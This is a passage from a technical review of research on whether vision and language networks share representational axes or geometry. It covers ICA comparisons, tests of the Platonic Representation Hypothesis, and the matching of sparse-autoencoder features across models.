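| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 transformers | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 categories | 12 networks | No difference (p > 0.99) |
| Number of parameters | 162 networks | Correlation of 0.08 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 networks | Rank correlation of −0.04 |

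They conclude that no single design choice accounts for sharing. The evidence is good for size and accuracy, where the samples are large and the correlations close to zero. It is weaker for some of the other factors. Contrastive methods, which train a network to give two versions of the same picture similar embeddings, scored 1.76 standard deviations above the alternatives, a large difference that ten networks may be too few to confirm.

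The training task clearly does matter in the one group of networks where it varied widely. These networks came from Taskonomy, a benchmark in which each network is trained on a different visual task, such as estimating depth or removing noise. Their group averages were 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks. Training data may also matter at the extremes. Among four otherwise identical networks, the one trained only on faces averaged 0.056, while two trained on varied objects averaged 0.102 and 0.106. The conclusion therefore seems to hold for broadly trained networks but not for narrowly trained ones.

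The scores also depend on which networks are in the collection. At least 64 of the 162 learned to classify the same ImageNet categories, which favours any network that resembles them. Leaving out a network's own architectural family changed the scores only moderately, but this doesn't remove the effect of training data shared across families.

If design explains little, the shared dimensions might reflect the visual world itself. Mahner and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the networks with macaques and people. Networks with higher average scores were better at predicting the activity of neurons in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74). They were also better at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (0.76).

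Among untrained networks, sharing still predicted people's choices (0.67) but not the macaque recordings (0.06). Some of the agreement with human judgement therefore seems to need no learning, which makes the macaque result more informative than the human one.

#### Shared does not mean important

Dimensions specific to one network contribute as much to its similarity structure as shared ones do, even though people can rarely say what they represent. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the network's similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to how widely networks shared the dimension (rank correlation 0.01 over all dimensions). Studying only the shared dimensions would therefore miss a large part of what shapes the network's geometry.

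This measures importance for the similarities among pictures, and removing a dimension from that summary doesn't show what would happen to the network's output.

### Principal components across networks

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, counted far more dimensions and used a looser test of sharing. They ran PCA on each layer they sampled, using 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes, and kept every component that the data could support. They did this for four sets of networks:

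| What varied | Networks | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 20 ResNet-18 | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers | 149,743 |
| Training task | 9 ResNet-50 | 43,132 |
| Random weights, no training | 20 ResNet-18 | 9,413 |

They scored each component by predicting it from other networks' activity on 872 further photographs. Each prediction was a weighted sum of the activations in all of one network's sampled layers. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the photographs by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and correlated the predictions with the actual values on the remaining fifth. The component's score is the median correlation across all the other networks in its set.

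In each set of trained networks, the scores ranged from about 0 to nearly 1. Most components scored near 0, but a small minority could be predicted almost perfectly from any other network in the set. The pattern was similar whether the networks differed in starting point, architecture or task, and highly shared components appeared in both early and late layers. This is consistent with Mahner and colleagues' conclusion that architecture has little influence. But all nine networks in the task set were trained on ImageNet pictures, so that comparison provides less evidence about the effect of training data.

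Shared components in late layers again had more recognisable content. Chen and Bonner used the 100 most shared components from just before the output of the networks in the task set to make a two-dimensional map of the photographs. Distances on the map correlated at 0.35 with distances between embeddings of the photographs' captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least shared components and 0.03 for the most shared components of untrained networks. Untrained networks shared many components, but these mostly reflected simple properties such as where a picture is bright or dark.

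Chen and Bonner also compared each network's geometry with brain scans of eight people who had seen the same photographs. Keeping only a trained network's ten or even five most shared components did not reduce its similarity to the brain, and slightly improved it on average. This is compatible with the finding that unshared dimensions matter as much as shared ones to a network's own geometry, since much of that geometry may have no counterpart in the brain.

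### What each study counts as a dimension

| | Yamagiwa and colleagues | Mahner and colleagues | Chen and Bonner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dimension is | An ICA axis | A non-negative column fitted to the similarities | A principal component of one layer |
| Number per trained network | 368 to 768 | 50 | About 1,800 to 7,900 on average, over all sampled layers |
| Its counterpart is | One axis | One dimension | Any weighted sum of activations |
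| Agreement is | A correlation | A squared cosine, corrected for chance | A correlation on new pictures |

The third row is the most relevant to shared axes. If $X$ holds the other network's activations and $w$ the fitted weights, the prediction is $Xw$. Rotating the activations to $XR$ and the weights to $R^{\top}w$ gives the same prediction, and the weights keep the same length, so ridge regression does equally well. Chen and Bonner's scores would therefore be just as high after a random rotation of the other network's axes. A high score means that the other network contains the same information in linear form, but the two networks may still have no axis in common.

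They also tried a stricter test on the networks with different starting points, predicting each component from only the best-correlated column of the other network's data. The scores fell, as expected, but the same components tended to rank highest. Similarly, in the study by Mahner and colleagues, one-to-one scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with scores from a regression that could combine several dimensions. In practice, then, dimensions that another network can reproduce as a mixture also tend to have a good single counterpart in that network, although this isn't mathematically necessary.

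How many dimensions appear to be shared also depends on the method used to define them. Chen and Bonner found that most components are specific to one network, partly because they counted every component equally, however little the activations vary along it. Components with more variance tended to have higher scores, though even some of the ten largest in a layer scored low. Mahner and colleagues' 50 dimensions leave out most of the directions with little variance, and among the dimensions that remain, importance is unrelated to how widely a dimension is shared.

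Neither of the larger studies used ICA, so the direct evidence that ICA axes recur across image networks still comes from five networks, with correlations shown for one pair. Extending the ICA analysis to the 162 networks would require more pictures than Mahner and colleagues used. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 coordinates before its output, so their 22,248 pictures provide about 11 per coordinate. With so few pictures, ICA could search that many directions and find spikes that are only noise.

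## Evidence between images and words

To compare an image network with a word model, Yamagiwa and colleagues paired images with words using the names of the ImageNet categories, since photographs have no dictionary translations.

### Pairing photographs with words

Yamagiwa and colleagues reused the photographs from their comparison of image networks to link the axes of ViT-Base to the 300 axes of English fastText.

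1. Split each category's name into single words and keep those in the fastText vocabulary. "King snake, kingsnake" yields "king" and "snake". Drop any category that has no such word.
2. Pair every photograph with every word from its category's name. The 100 photographs of king snakes give 100 pairs with "king" and another 100 with "snake".
3. Correlate the photographs' scores on each ViT-Base axis with the words' scores on each fastText axis. Weight each pair inversely to its frequency, so that words occurring in many category names don't dominate.
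4. Match the axes greedily, as before, and sort the pairs from most to least correlated.

One of the five strongest matches pairs ViT-Base's alcohol axis with a fastText axis on which the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine" score high. FastText learned only from text, so its axis must come from how people write about drinks.

The heatmap of these matches makes them look better than they are. For each ViT-Base axis, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the five categories with the highest average scores. They then showed only the word from each category's name that scored highest on the matched fastText axis. On an axis for reptiles, "king snake" would therefore appear as "snake", hiding the poor fit of "king". The heatmaps for languages don't have this problem.

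The actual correlations would be more informative, but the paper plots them only between English and the other languages, between fastText and BERT, and between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12. Correlations between images and words would need to be fairly high to count as evidence. All the photographs in a category come with the same words, so the best match expected by chance is about 0.11, as in the comparison among image networks. A single category with extreme scores on both axes could also raise a correlation a great deal.

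### What category names can test

A word has the same score whichever photograph it is paired with, so its score can't reflect differences between photographs of the same kind of object. This limits how strongly word axes and image axes can correlate. If half of the variance on an image axis is within categories, no word axis can correlate with it at more than √0.5 ≈ 0.71. An image axis for lighting or camera angle, which varies mostly within categories, could correlate only weakly with any word axis.

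Splitting names such as "king snake" into separate words usually lowers the correlations, since most of what fastText learned about "king" is unrelated to snakes. But some of the noise is systematic and could produce false matches. ImageNet has over a hundred categories for dog breeds, many named after places, so an image axis for dogs might correlate with a word axis for countries or regions.

Even a strong match leaves some doubt about what the axes represent. The image axis might respond to the shape of bottles while the word axis responds to alcoholic drinks, and categories such as "beer bottle" and "wine bottle" would score high on both. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If two things usually occur together, a correlation can't show which of them a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this problem against claims that networks share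 a geometry, and argues that methods based on covariance cannot resolve it. Pictures that separate bottles from alcohol would help, because an alcohol axis should give low scores to water bottles and high scores to beer in a glass.

### The role of CLIP

ViT-Base is an awkward choice for this comparison because its weights come from CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. This version learned from about two billion captioned pictures, and the captions could have given ViT-Base axes that resemble those of a word model.

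Yamagiwa and colleagues reply that ViT-Base also aligns well with ResMLP-12 and Swin-S, which were trained without captions. They conclude that the match with fastText is not merely a result of CLIP's training on images and text. The alignment with ResMLP-12 and Swin-S does make it unlikely that captions created all of ViT-Base's axes.

The heatmap doesn't show that ResMLP-12 and Swin-S share axes with fastText. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched both networks only to ViT-Base, keeping the order that ViT-Base's axes had received from fastText. Two axes that correlate with the same ViT-Base axis need not correlate with each other. The ResMLP-12 and Swin-S panels show a similar pattern, which suggests that they often do, but an easy direct calculation would have answered the question.

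The other networks also had human help, because they were trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. This helps less than captions do, because a classifier is given the categories only as numbers, and nothing in those numbers indicates that "beer bottle" and "wine bottle" share a word. If such a network puts both on one axis, the similarity must come from the pictures. But people chose the categories, largely following the distinctions between nouns, and the comparison uses the names of those same categories to pair pictures with words.

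A cleaner test would need:

- an image network that learned from pictures alone, without labels or captions
- a language model that learned from text alone
- pictures that nobody selected by category, paired with whole descriptions instead of fragments of names
- direct matching between the two models, scored on new pairs
- shuffled pairs and random rotations as baselines

Research on shared geometry has already met most of the conditions about models and data.

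### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that capable models recover something about the world that produces them.

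They describe a model $f$ by its *kernel*, the table of inner products between its embeddings:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle .$$

Rotating the embeddings leaves this table unchanged, so the hypothesis concerns shared geometry. So does their theoretical argument for it. They consider models that learn which observations occur close together, and show that under idealised conditions the kernel approaches

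$$\log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)} + \text{constant},$$

which measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. If every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event in the world, these statistics are the same for pictures and sentences, and the two kernels agree. Nothing in the argument favours one set of axes over another, since any rotation of $f$ satisfies the equation equally well.

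To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, and measured how often the two kinds of model agreed about which items are close together. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k} .$$

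Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ and reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the score reached only 0.16. This means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both models, whereas about 0.1 would match by chance. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

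### Scores that grow with the size of the model

Gröger and colleagues reran this experiment on 204 pairs of image and language models. Besides the problem of searching many layers, they found that some similarity measures rise as models get wider, even if the models have nothing in common.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two kernels as wholes, can give unrelated models a high score when they have many more dimensions than items. Unrelated points in such a space are nearly at right angles to one another, so every kernel has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For pure Gaussian noise with $n$ items and $d$ dimensions in both models, the formulas imply a CKA of about $d/(d+n)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose activity is concentrated in fewer directions. The nearest-neighbour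 score, using $k$ neighbours, has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 here, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Gröger and colleagues then corrected every score using shuffled pairs. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well a rotation fits one model to the other, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

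### Larger collections

With only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection and may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They mainly compared DINOv2, an image network trained without labels or captions, with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters.

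Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million, and agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Both final values are far above chance, but the models almost never have the same close neighbours. For a picture of a car, for example, the nearest neighbour in the image network may be another car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

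Some decline is expected when a task gets harder, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of image networks and pairs of language models, with up to a million items. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, whatever the size of the collection. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed between 35% and 45% of the time. Agreement between images and text remained stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that the test always compared the closest 1%. Image and language models therefore seem to share only fairly coarse information, such as which broad category an item belongs to. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is coarse in this way.

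They also checked whether newer language models continue the upward trend. Across 55 models, it partly continued when they measured ability by benchmarks close to next-word prediction, but levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. The image network, which was the same for every language model, may have limited the agreement, although larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result.

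In a further experiment, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet pictures with detailed descriptions to compare the agreement between image and language models with the agreement between image networks. The image-language agreement was 83–92% of the agreement between image networks when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the rank order of all the distances. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the embeddings vary most. When the researchers kept only the three strongest of these directions in each model, RSA between images and text was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

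Within single categories, however, RSA scores reached 77–85% of the level for image networks, a larger share than for the collection as a whole. The results therefore don't show a simple split between agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine structure.

### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Separating these factors required a global measure that ignores exact distances.

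A study by You and colleagues compared image and language models using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items in a model. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links two models have in common. All 204 pairs of image and language models scored significantly above chance on both this measure and the nearest-neighbour score, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models converge in global structure as well as in local neighbourhoods.

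The two measures overlap by construction, though. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two items, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. A high correlation is therefore partly a result of this overlap, and the tree is weaker evidence of global agreement than its name suggests. For images and text, You and colleagues used only the original 1,024 pairs, so the problem of sparse collections remains. They also tested 143 pairs of video and language models, all of which scored significantly above chance on both measures.

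Their second test asked whether models agree on the lengths of the links they share. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two models and a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement.

| $\tau$ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Share of neighbour score kept | Share of spanning-tree score kept |
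|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The bottom row is weak evidence against shared distances, because it requires agreement to within about 1%, which few people would expect from an image network and a language model. The top row suggests that the lengths typically differ by 15 to 20%, but this estimate is rough because the correction for chance and the choice of layers also affect the scores. Even a difference that small may not indicate close agreement, since distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. The stronger evidence is that the link between alignment and model ability weakened as $\tau$ became smaller, at both the local and the global scale.

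### Replies from the defenders

Huh and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. They set CKA aside in 2024 because it showed only a weak trend, and argued that it may be too strict. For example, it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. This reasonably answers the loss of global agreement, but it doesn't address the finding that in Koepke and colleagues' larger collections, the models disagree about very similar items.

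They also acknowledged that a picture and its caption contain different information, which limits how closely any two models can agree. They showed that more detailed captions improve alignment. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this but found that the improvement stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words, with alignment still well below that between image networks.

In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) offer a different defence of the original hypothesis, which Cheung helped propose. They rotated the embeddings of four image networks into a common space and measured how much the networks disagreed about each of 1,024 pictures. Alignment with language models was up to twice as high on the pictures with the least disagreement as on randomly chosen ones. Removing the quarter with the most disagreement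 raised alignment for every combination of image and language model. A low average can therefore hide much stronger convergence on some pictures. But two of the four image networks came from CLIP, so the pictures the networks agree on may be the ones easiest to describe in words.

In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, argues that finding what models have in common explains more than listing their differences. He says language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain similar information by design, while much of what we see is hard to put into words.

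*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the alignment but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

### From geometry to axes

The strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis would come close to implying shared axes, because ICA would find the same axes in two spiky clouds of exactly the same shape. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that methods for aligning whole representations treat rotated versions as equivalent, while methods that extract individual concepts usually add the assumption that only a few underlying features are active for any one item.

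Two models can agree about nearest neighbours without sharing axes. Suppose both group cars tightly together and ships tightly together. Every car's ten nearest neighbours are then cars in both models, and the nearest-neighbour score is high. But one model may place the two groups along a single direction, which ICA would find as an axis for vehicles, while the other places them at right angles, which gives separate axes for cars and ships.

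Weak global agreement, on the other hand, doesn't rule out a few shared axes. Let $C$ be the table of correlations between the whitened axes of two models with $d$ dimensions each. If we take many pairs of different items and correlate their inner products in one model with those in the other, the result is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k,l} C_{kl}^2 .$$

A measure of geometry can't distinguish a few perfectly shared axes from many weakly shared ones. With 768 dimensions, 20 perfectly shared axes and no other agreement would give a value of 20/768 ≈ 0.026. The value would be the same if every axis had a partner and each pair correlated at only 0.16. The first case would be an important discovery, but the second would be of little use for labeling axes.

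Without whitening, a few strong directions dominate the measure, as they did in Koepke and colleagues' CKA scores. If most pictures hardly vary along an axis, such as one for alcohol, then whether the models share that axis would barely affect the result.

The million Wikipedia pairs that Koepke and colleagues assembled would allow a direct test. DINOv2's base version has 768 dimensions and OpenLLaMA has 3,200, so the ratios of dimensions to items would be about 0.0008 and 0.003, both below the 0.006 in Yamagiwa and colleagues' fastText analysis. If images and text share only coarse structure, axes for broad subjects such as drinks or ships should match, but axes for finer distinctions such as a car's pose or make should not.

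## Features matched across large language models

The ICA comparisons so far used at most 768 axes per model, and the language studies mostly used 300. Large language models are harder to compare this way because they probably represent many more features than they have dimensions, a few of their activations are far larger than the rest, and different models split the same text into different tokens.

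### Why large language models are harder to compare

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the hope behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs): only a few features are active on each token, so a dictionary with more features than dimensions can still describe the activation.

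Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are active at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out. ICA would return only two axes here, which could not line up with all three directions.

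Very large activations distort ICA in a different way. Suppose one activation in a thousand is a hundred times as long as the others. Its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, so these rare activations account for about 91% of the total squared length. Whitening would then rescale the data mainly according to them.

Pairing items across models also takes more work. Like BERT, these models produce a new activation each time a token occurs, so the natural pair is the same position in the same text. But one model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) solved this for four models by extending whichever model's stretch of text was shortest until all four stretches matched, then taking each model's activation at the last token. In English web text, every model had a single matching token in 93% of cases, and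 the few failures involved very long numbers and scripts such as Khmer.

### ICA on three language models

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected one million residual-stream activations per layer and analysed each layer separately. Ordinary FastICA often failed on this data, so they made three changes:

- *Row normalisation.* They divided each activation by its length before whitening, so that no token could dominate. This discards whatever information the lengths carried.
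- *A relaxed convergence rule.* FastICA normally finishes only when every component has almost stopped changing from one step to the next, so a few oscillating components can make a whole layer fail. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had settled, and flagged the rest.
- *Fewer components.* If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The original method succeeded on 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Row normalisation raised this to 8, and adding the relaxed rule raised it to 10.

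Expert annotators labelled 50 randomly chosen components from each model to find out whether the components were readable. They looked at high-scoring examples, then wrote sentences to test each label. One GPT-2 component scored −22.7 at "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", but 1.5 at "through" when "through" replaced "after". The annotators were highly confident of 127 of the 150 labels and found 8 components unclear. A second expert supported 121 of the 127 and partly supported the other six.

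These results are encouraging, but the sample included only components that had converged, and the second expert saw the original labels. The results would also be easier to interpret if random directions or SAE features had been labelled in the same way for comparison, especially since Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from untrained networks can get good labels.

The annotators classed 54 of the 150 components as mainly about a particular word, although others tracked sentence structure or broad topics such as video games. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to become active (rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50). ICA's search for non-Gaussian directions may therefore favour axes for particular tokens and short phrases.

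Liu and Han also tested the components on SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. In one test, a classifier must recognise a text's topic from a handful of features. ICA did about as well as publicly released SAEs and better than PCA. Another test removes the features most associated with one topic and checks whether this harms the classifier for that topic more than the classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than SAEs when the test removed few features, but lost this advantage as more were removed. Liu and Han caution that the second test can be sensitive to its settings.

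ICA and SAEs find partly the same directions. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Among the labelled GPT-2 components, these similarities ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44. The best match among about 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would be roughly 0.15, so the median is clearly above chance, but the component at 0.10 has no real counterpart among the SAE features.

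Liu and Han did not match components between GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen. Their browsing tool only links similar components in neighbouring layers of the same model. Some labels sound alike, such as those for repeated text in GPT-2 and Gemma, but components with similar labels may not be active on the same tokens. *ICA Lens* is therefore evidence that ICA works on language models, but not that its axes recur across them.

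### How researchers match sparse dictionaries

Most attempts to match individual features across language models have used SAEs. For an activation $h$, an SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $z$ lists how active each feature is, $\sigma$ removes negative values and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero. Some SAEs do this with an L1 penalty on total activity, while TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ most active features.

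If two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare their features' directions by cosine similarity. Different models don't share a coordinate system, so researchers usually run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations. They then pair the features using one of the matching methods described earlier, usually the Hungarian algorithm or each feature's best match with repeats allowed.

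Features that activate on very few tokens can correlate by chance, so matching them across models requires a minimum number of activations. Suppose one model has 32,768 features, each active on 10 of 100,000 tokens, and a feature in another model is equally rare. By chance, about 33 of the 32,768 features will share one active token with that feature, which gives a correlation of about 0.1. If each feature were active on only two tokens, one shared token would give a correlation of 0.5.

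### Transformers and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, then ran the models on a million tokens. For every Pythia feature, they found its highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

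| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Features of a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Repeating only the SAE training lowers the average from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the language model as well lowers it to 0.76, and changing the architecture to Mamba lowers it only slightly further, to 0.74. Wang and colleagues also compared the results feature by feature. For over 60% of Pythia features, it made almost no difference whether the other model was Mamba or the retrained Pythia. Matches tended to occur at similar relative depths.

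The two models differed mainly in architecture, since both used the same tokenizer and learned from the same text collection. Correlations near 1 mostly involved simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, while more complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Any network that uses the same tokenizer receives each token's identity as input, so some of the best matches may require little learning. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would show how many of them do.

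### Similar arrangements of features

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features are arranged similarly in two models. They paired features by correlating their activity, then compared the decoder directions using singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method finds weighted sums of coordinates that correlate across the two spaces. Rotating either space doesn't affect the SVCCA score.

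The score between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. A stricter comparison of the distances between features gave 0.195, which is much weaker but still far above chance.

These scores cover a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, kept only pairs whose features shared a word among their top five tokens, and dropped features that shared a partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, but only 7% for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Features that matched well individually also weren't always arranged similarly. Some sets of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03. The results therefore support a shared geometry among selected features, but don't show that most features have counterparts.

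### Four models with different tokenizers

Both 2024 studies compared models that shared a tokenizer. Ognev and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. They mainly studied a dictionary trained on several models at once, but as a control they also trained separate SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with one to two billion parameters.

The median best correlation between features in different models was 0.45, even though several features could be matched to the same partner. For comparison, the median was 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds, and only 0.14 between the models' raw coordinates. The typical pair of matched features shared 15 of their 50 most strongly activating tokens, when none would be expected by chance. SAE features therefore have counterparts in other model families, but often only rough ones.

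The gap between 0.77 and 0.45 is much larger than the corresponding gap in Wang and colleagues' study (0.81 and 0.74). Different training data and tokenizers may explain some of the difference. Ognev and colleagues also compared only one late layer per model, while Wang and colleagues searched every layer of Mamba for a match to each Pythia feature. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and different averages, so comparing them doesn't show that newer models have less in common.

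Individual matches also understate how much information the models share. A linear map between two models' raw activations explained 61% of the variance on average, while a feature that correlates at 0.45 with its match explains only about 20% of that match's variance. The two figures measure different things, but they fit the broader pattern that models share a good deal of geometry without having the same individual axes.

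### Two dictionaries from the same model

Some features may fail to match because of the SAEs, not the language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately with the Hungarian algorithm, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

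Training more SAEs kept revealing new features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A second SAE trained on the same model may therefore miss a feature even if that feature has a clear label.

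The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more features active at once, and more overlap with longer training or an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty may partly explain why the second set of SAEs in Wang and colleagues' study, which used one, agreed so well with the first.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other runs contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features were stable, returning in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. With an L1 penalty, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately.

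The unstable features mattered less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They tended to be rarer and often responded to fragments of words. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Although their individual directions changed between runs, these features were not simply noise, because as a group they occupied nearly the same subspace every time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. With so many directions in one plane, different runs can describe the same data using different features. A one-to-one comparison would count these as failed matches even though the planes match.

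Measuring the stability of features can also reveal a problem that can't be detected from their labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions could still score well.

#### Good reconstructions from different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can perform similarly without having the same features. They compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a version trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. On Gemma 2 2B, a variant of the TopK SAE shared only 2.2% of its features with the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the shared portion rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. The SAEs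 trained on less data already had reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token version.

Even these percentages may be too high as estimates of agreement between independent runs. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Gemma Scope's developers told them that every SAE had used the same seed.

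Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will eventually match, except possibly in their order, if the SAEs have the same objective and enough data, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique. The last two conditions are difficult to meet. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many solutions in which SAE training can get stuck.

#### Repeatability as a ceiling

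If two SAEs trained on the same language model share only 42% of their features, then SAEs trained separately on two models with identical internal features should also share only about 42%. A 42% overlap between two models would therefore not show any difference between them, although it would seem to show that most features are unique to one model.

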